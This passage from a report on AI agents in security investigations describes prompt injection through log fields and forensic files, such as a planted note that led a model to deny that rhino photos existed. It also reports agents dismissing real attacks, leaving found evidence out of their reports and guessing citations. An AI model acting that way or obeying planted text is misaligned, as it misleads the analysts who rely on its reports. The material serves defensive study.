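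Most of the improvement came from showing more evidence. Organising it probably helped too, but with 20 people per screen the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved about one unsafe request in four. The test was also very different from approving a hundred routine repairs a month, because reviewers knew to look for problems and half of the requests were bad.

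The last two screens let volunteers compare each request with a written restriction. The downgrade doesn't violate any of these restrictions, so the club's reviewer also needs evidence about the diagnosis.

| | Agent's summary | Original evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The new version is causing errors | A visitor wrote this in the browser-name field at 09:14 |
| Support | 300 errors since 09:10 | 300 requests from one address for pages that never existed |
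| Repair | Return to the previous version | The exact version, the machine, and the security holes that the new version fixed |
| Approval | The ticket mentions one | The change system contains none |

The first row alone would probably stop most reviewers, as long as the screen identifies the field's author. The chair can't read thousands of records, so something has to select the few that matter. If the agent selects them, it may leave out the ones that contradict its conclusion. Hossain and colleagues use a separate monitor that records the agent's actual tool calls and traces which data went into each file. The monitor detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 51 when part of its data was missing, so the screen should show what is missing.

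Once the chair approves the downgrade, the software should store her decision in the change system under her login, with the exact command and machine. If the agent then changes the command or the machine, the approval no longer matches and the software has to ask her again.

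## Checking whether a claim in a record is true

Even if the garden club applied every control described so far to the browser name that mentions a staff security test, it still wouldn't know whether staff were running one. They may have been, since security testers sometimes identify themselves in this field so that nobody mistakes them for intruders.

Records from trusted sources can be wrong too. The server's clock may be an hour slow, and a genuine login record may show the chair's name because somebody logged in with her stolen password.

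An investigator has to keep the visitor's text, rather than ignore it, and look elsewhere to find out whether it is true. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* that in digital forensics the suspect controls much of the evidence, and the examiner is obliged to read it closely.

A model may be unable to check a claim in a record against other evidence. Breitinger and colleagues put two photographs of rhinoceroses on a test disk, along with a note saying that an automated analysis had identified the animals as triceratopses and that the rhinoceros label should be disregarded. An open model, Gemma 4 12B, then reported that the disk held no pictures of rhinos. The model can process images, but the forensic tool returned every file as text, so the model couldn't check the photographs. This was a single run, and the answer did mention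 the note, so an alert examiner might have caught the error. The paper also cites a 2026 experiment by Thornton, in which comments claiming that code had already passed an audit didn't significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models. Those models could read the code itself, which may explain the difference.

Different claims need different checks:

| Claim in a record | How the club could check it | What would remain uncertain |
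|---|---|---|
| The backup finished | Restore a file from it | Whether the other files are intact |
| Staff are running a security test | Ask whoever schedules the tests | Whether this visitor is the tester |
| The new software version causes these errors | Send the same requests to test copies of both versions | Whether the live server differs from the copies |

The last check could also expose false explanations like AIOpsDoom's.

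### How much a reassuring entry should count

Suppose the club starts with a 20% estimate that an intruder controls its web server. It then finds a "no malware found" message in the server's log. This message appears on 90% of mornings when the server is safe and on 90% of mornings when it is compromised, because an intruder can leave the scanner's usual message in place or write it themselves.

Bayes' rule gives the new estimate:

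P(C | E) = P(E | C) × P(C) / [P(E | C) × P(C) + P(E | S) × P(S)]

Here C means that the server is compromised, S that it is safe, and E that the entry appears. For the scan message, this is

0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.90 = 20%

The message doesn't change the probability of a compromise. Suppose a separate network sensor, which the intruder can't control, reports no unusual connections. It reports this on 90% of safe mornings and 5% of compromised ones. The table shows both cases for 1,000 mornings, 200 of them compromised.

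| Entry | Compromised mornings with the entry | Safe mornings with the entry | Chance of compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan message from the server | 180 | 720 | 180 / 900 = 20% |
| Clean report from the sensor | 10 | 720 | 10 / 730 = about 1.4% |

Both entries are equally common on safe mornings, but the sensor's report is stronger evidence of safety because it is rare on compromised ones. The wording of the entries doesn't affect the calculation, although Kwon found that confident wording strongly influences models.

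The result depends heavily on the 5%. If an intruder could make the sensor give a clean report half the time, the same report would lower the club's estimate only to about 12%. With the 5% figure, the chance of compromise rises to about 70% on a morning without a clean report.

Several entries can be combined by working with odds. *Split the Labor* (2026) describes the method, which starts from the prior odds and adds one term for each source:

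log odds after = log odds before + Σ log [P(Eᵢ | C) / P(Eᵢ | S)]

The club's prior odds are 1 to 4. The scan message leaves them unchanged, and the sensor's report divides them by 18, giving 1 to 72, or about 1.4% again. This result is exact only if the rates are correct and the sources err independently. The club would have to estimate the rates from past incidents, and a small organisation may have had none.

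### Corroboration and shared dependencies

Investigators usually compare three kinds of records. Host records come from the machine and cover its programs and files. Network records come from equipment that monitors traffic between machines. Identity records come from the system that checks logins. If the guest account gained administrator rights at 09:13, the host records should show the change, the identity records should show who was logged in, and the network records should show a connection.

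Suppose the club buys a second sensor with the same error rates, and it also reports nothing unusual. If the two sensors err independently, the probability of compromise falls to 1 in 1,296, or about 0.08%. If both read from the same network tap and always give the same result, the probability stays at 1.4%. Treating the two reports as independent in that case would make the estimate 18 times too low.

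Shared dependencies like this are easy to overlook:

| Sources that look separate | What they share | How they fail together |
|---|---|---|
| System log and firewall log on one machine | The machine | An intruder who controls it can falsify both |
| Login, application and change records | One stolen password | All three name the chair |
| Two network sensors | A network tap | Neither sees traffic that takes another route |
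| Three logs with matching times | A time server | All three give the same wrong time |

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard formula for the loss. If k sources have normally distributed errors of equal size, and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, together they are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent sources. Three sources with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.5, and no number of such sources is ever worth more than two.

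Language models often treat copies of one report as independent confirmation. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested models on false claims about invented people, supported by invented news reports. When three outlets instead of one printed the same text, the share of claims that Llama 3.2 accepted rose from 6% to 71%, and phi4's share rose from 21% to 90%. Adding a note that the reports were reprints of one story did not significantly change either model's share, but it reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 76% to zero. In operations, an alert, a ticket and an incident summary may likewise all quote one log record.

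Telling a model to count each source only once is only a partial remedy. Shao and colleagues gave models three reports from each of two sources and compared their answers with the exact probability. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, but doing so made their answers less accurate when reports from the same source erred independently, because they ignored real evidence. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse in that case but improved when the reports were exact copies. An operator therefore needs to know how strongly the sources depend on each other, information that the experiment supplied in the prompt.

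Adding more models as checkers has the same limitation. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) cites a study by Kohli in which nine model judges from seven families provided about as much information as two independent votes. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that agents sharing an upstream tool may amount to far fewer independent sources than there are agents. Three agents that query the club's log store would all read the same false entry.

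Cross-checking can still be useful. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes a system that combined agents for log analysis, email verification and IP scanning and cut false positives by 41.3%. That figure measures only false positives, so it doesn't show how the system would handle an attacker who had written to all three sources.

The evidence needed for a cross-check may not exist either. In *APTInvestBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) rebuilt intrusions from published reports and identified the records that would prove each of the attacker's actions. In the ten scenarios in their main tests, the full set of records could prove 97.3% of the actions. Host records alone could prove 85.3%, and network records alone 37.3%. Only 25.3% of the actions could be proved from host records alone and also from network records alone. An investigator who distrusted the compromised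 machine's records would therefore be unable to prove most of the intruder's actions.

### Hardware attestation

The club could trust its sensor more if it could verify which software the sensor was running. Hardware attestation does this with a security chip. As the machine starts, each program hashes the next one before running it, and the chip combines that hash with the value already in one of its registers:

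new value = H(old value || hash of the next program)

Software can extend the register in this way but can't set it to an arbitrary value. A verifier on another machine then sends a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the register's value. The verifier compares the value with the one that approved software would produce.

A valid answer supports only the claim that a machine with this chip loaded these programs when it last started. The random number shows that the answer is fresh. The answer doesn't show that the programs are free of flaws, or that nobody has broken into one of them since. An intruder who exploits a running program may leave the register unchanged.

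Attestation also can't establish that a program's input was true. An attested web server would still copy the visitor's claim about a security test into the log. In the Bayesian example, attestation gives the club some reason to believe that an intruder hasn't replaced the sensor's software, which supports the 5% figure, but it can't show that the sensor receives all the traffic.

Developers could use the same method to show which software recorded an agent's trace, but few seem to. Wang and colleagues surveyed agent tracing and found little reporting of tamper-evident or attested traces.

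### System provenance graphs

A whole-system provenance graph records how programs, files and connections affected one another. The kernel, the core of the operating system, logs an event whenever a program starts another program, opens a connection, or reads or writes a file. Other software links these events into a graph. For the guest account, part of it might look like this:

```
visitor's connection -> web server -> command shell -> account list
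```

This path would support the claim that a command shell started by the web server changed the account list. It would contradict a log entry recording that an administrator made the change from the usual console. But it wouldn't show whether the change was permitted, because a hired tester who broke in through the website would leave the same path.

Building such a path usually takes several records. In one example from *APTInvestBench*, a file-creation record gives only the process number of the program that created the file, and a separate record links that number to the program's name. Of the actions that the full telemetry could prove, 70.1% needed at least two records.

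The graph can also include too many possible causes. A web server may have handled thousands of requests before it started the shell, and the kernel can't detect which of them led the program to do so. A graph built to avoid missing any cause therefore links the account change to all of them. An intruder who controls the kernel can also falsify the recorded events.

Even a correct path through the graph of an agent's run shows only what influenced the agent's decision. Wang and colleagues distinguish this from what supports the decision, since a false memory can cause an action without justifying it. The graph may prove that the visitor's text led the agent to close an alert, which is useful to know afterwards, but that doesn't make the decision correct.

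### Missing records and deliberate noise

An empty search result is also evidence, though often weak. Suppose a search would find something on 30% of compromised mornings and, by mistake, on 5% of safe ones. If it finds nothing, the club should lower its estimate of the chance of compromise from 20% to about 16%. An agent would be wrong to treat the empty result as proof of safety, because the search misses 70% of compromised mornings.

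Agents often dismiss real attacks when their searches find nothing. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, gave five types of agent 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from attacks, and let them search the surrounding records. When the searches returned nothing, four of the five types dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. Asking an agent to review its own decision made the results worse. One type corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong.

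Their alternative, AIDA, requires the investigating agent to commit to a proposed decision, which a second agent challenges in a separate context. A third agent judges the dispute, requires stronger evidence for a dismissal, and can order more searches. AIDA missed 3.1% of attack alerts, while the best of the other five missed 40.4%. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the others.

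The separate challenge is a sensible idea, but the benchmark makes the result hard to interpret. Two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have missed five attacks, while AIDA missed seven. The agents didn't know this in advance, but it means the attacks in the test varied very little. The benchmark also included no text planted to mislead the agents. If it had, all of AIDA's agents would have read the same planted record.

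Attackers can create gaps on purpose. Breitinger and colleagues distinguish between destroying evidence, hiding it from a particular reader, and obstructing the reader, for example by supplying more material than fits in a model's context. Attackers can also use noise to lead the agent to a convenient wrong answer. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) reports that one diagnostic agent often failed to examine all the available files and tended to choose the first anomaly it detected. An attacker who knew this could cause a conspicuous but harmless fault just before the real attack.

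When a search returns no results, the software around the agent can report whether the source contained no match or whether records are missing because the source stopped sending them or the club never collected them. An operator can also find out in advance which gaps matter. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) removes one kind of information at a time from agents' own traces and measures which failures can still be diagnosed. The club could do the same with the records of a past incident.

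### Requiring the model to cite records

Developers often require a model to cite the evidence for its conclusions. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) describes an agent that examines device logs from energy systems and must support each finding with specific entries, including the time, device and content. This requirement makes invented evidence easier to detect. The agent may name only attack types on a supplied list and returns an empty list of anomalies if the logs support none of them, so an attack of an unlisted type may also produce an empty list.

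A citation needs a reliable link to a record. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, asked models to work out which record an agent had cited, given labels such as "in-3". In 28 cases, the researchers withheld the table linking labels to records, which the models needed to answer properly. Claude Sonnet still named a source in 26 of these cases, and 22 of its answers were correct guesses. A test that checked only the answers would have counted those guesses as correct. Supplying the table increased the number of properly supported answers.

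Agents also leave out evidence they have found. In *APTInvestBench*, eleven models retrieved enough records to prove an average of 44.3% of the provable actions, but the citations in their reports proved only 25.0%. An analyst who reads only the citations may therefore underestimate the intrusion.

Even a complete set of citations can support a false conclusion. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* describes a system that achieved 99.6% "evidence linkage" on 1,000 alerts, but the links went to public catalogues of attacks, detection rules and software flaws. A catalogue entry describing what an attack looks like can't show that one took place. Similarly, an agent could conclude that a visit was a staff test and accurately cite the browser name as evidence, even though the visitor supplied that name.

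### Checking conclusions with rules

The design by Gazani and colleagues is neurosymbolic, meaning that it combines a neural network, such as a language model, with explicit rules. It applies a filter and a model-based screen to incoming alerts, and it also checks the model's answer. The answer must follow a fixed format, and its action must be "block IP", "delete file", "kill process" or "none". The check rejects answers containing shell commands or reports of actions that the system never took.

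These checks don't test whether the diagnosis is correct. A model misled by the visitor's false explanation can answer "none", which is a permitted action in the correct format. The design also relies on prompting the language model to review its own answer, so the check isn't a fixed rule in the usual sense. Gazani and colleagues assess each alert in isolation, without comparing it with a second source. Their 20 test attacks were overrides, role-play, misuse of tools and attempts to extract data, and the test didn't measure how the design handles false explanations.

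Rules could be more effective if they checked claims against other records. The club could forbid its agent to attribute an alert to a staff test unless the test calendar, which only staff can edit, has an entry for that time and server. Ordinary code can enforce this without interpreting the visitor's text. However, somebody has to write such a rule for each excuse, and the calendar has to be correct. The rule would also allow the agent to mistake an intrusion for a test if it happened during a real test on the same server.

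### Judgment integrity

A more general proposal is that irrelevant text should never change a model's conclusion. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, call this judgment integrity and define it as

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

Here q is the user's question, d is the untrusted data the agent has to read, and J is the agent's decision. The symbol δ stands for added text that doesn't change the correct answer, such as a sentence in a research paper praising the paper itself.

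Qu and colleagues examined eleven defence systems and found that none fully enforced this property. CaMeL, for example, fully protects the choice of tools and the flow of data, but not the model's assessment. They explain that a system can keep untrusted text from affecting which tool is chosen, but can't keep it from affecting a judgment that depends on reading it.

The definition also requires knowing which text is irrelevant. The claim about a staff test shouldn't affect the club's conclusion if an intruder wrote it, but it may be the correct explanation if the club's tester did. Investigators have to find out who wrote that sentence before they can apply the test to it. Other text from the same visitor, such as a path requested to probe for a known weakness, should change the conclusion.

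*Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) measured a narrower version of the problem, in models that return only a probability, an option or a score. The researchers added comments that argued for a wrong answer without stating any new facts. The software labelled these comments as external, but they still overturned 34.7% of the correct decisions of Jev, a commercial model, and 47% to 67% of those of five other models. A separate check found that some comments had broken the researchers' rules, and accounting for this lowers Jev's figure to 30.1%. Jev was most vulnerable on questions that required an overall judgment of a long story, which are the study's closest match to an incident investigation.

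Their defence, the Provenance Gate, asks the model the same question without the outside comments and uses that answer. It stopped all 75 successful attacks on Jev, and the comments can't affect its output because the model never reads them. Telling the model to ignore the comments stopped only 41. But the gate needs correct labels, and the researchers acknowledge that it fails if the main record contains unlabelled text from an attacker. Web logs have that problem unless the club labels each field. The gate would also remove the visitor's path, which may be the best evidence of an attack.

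The club could instead compare two runs, one with visitors' text and one without, and let the text raise an alert's priority but never lower it. This follows from the Bayesian example, since an intruder can write a reassuring sentence as easily as an honest visitor can. Attackers could still cause false alarms, and an honest tester's note would no longer save anyone work. The experiment didn't test this version.

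### What current tests don't measure

The existing experiments each cover part of the problem:

| Test | Real or reconstructed attack or fault | Text planted to mislead a model | Several kinds of telemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIOpsDoom | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tsegai and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| *APTInvestBench* | Yes | No | Yes |
| *Same Facts, Different Decision* | No | Yes | No |

No published test appears to combine a real fault, a planted false explanation and at least one sensor the attacker can't control, and then score whether the agent's explanation is true. Such a test would also need cases in which an outsider's claim is correct, because otherwise an agent could score perfectly by rejecting everything outsiders write.

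These experiments also don't measure how often supposedly separate sources fail together in working organisations. Shao and colleagues could calculate exact answers because they chose the correlation between reports. The club would have to guess both that correlation and the 5% chance that its sensor gives a clean report during an intrusion.
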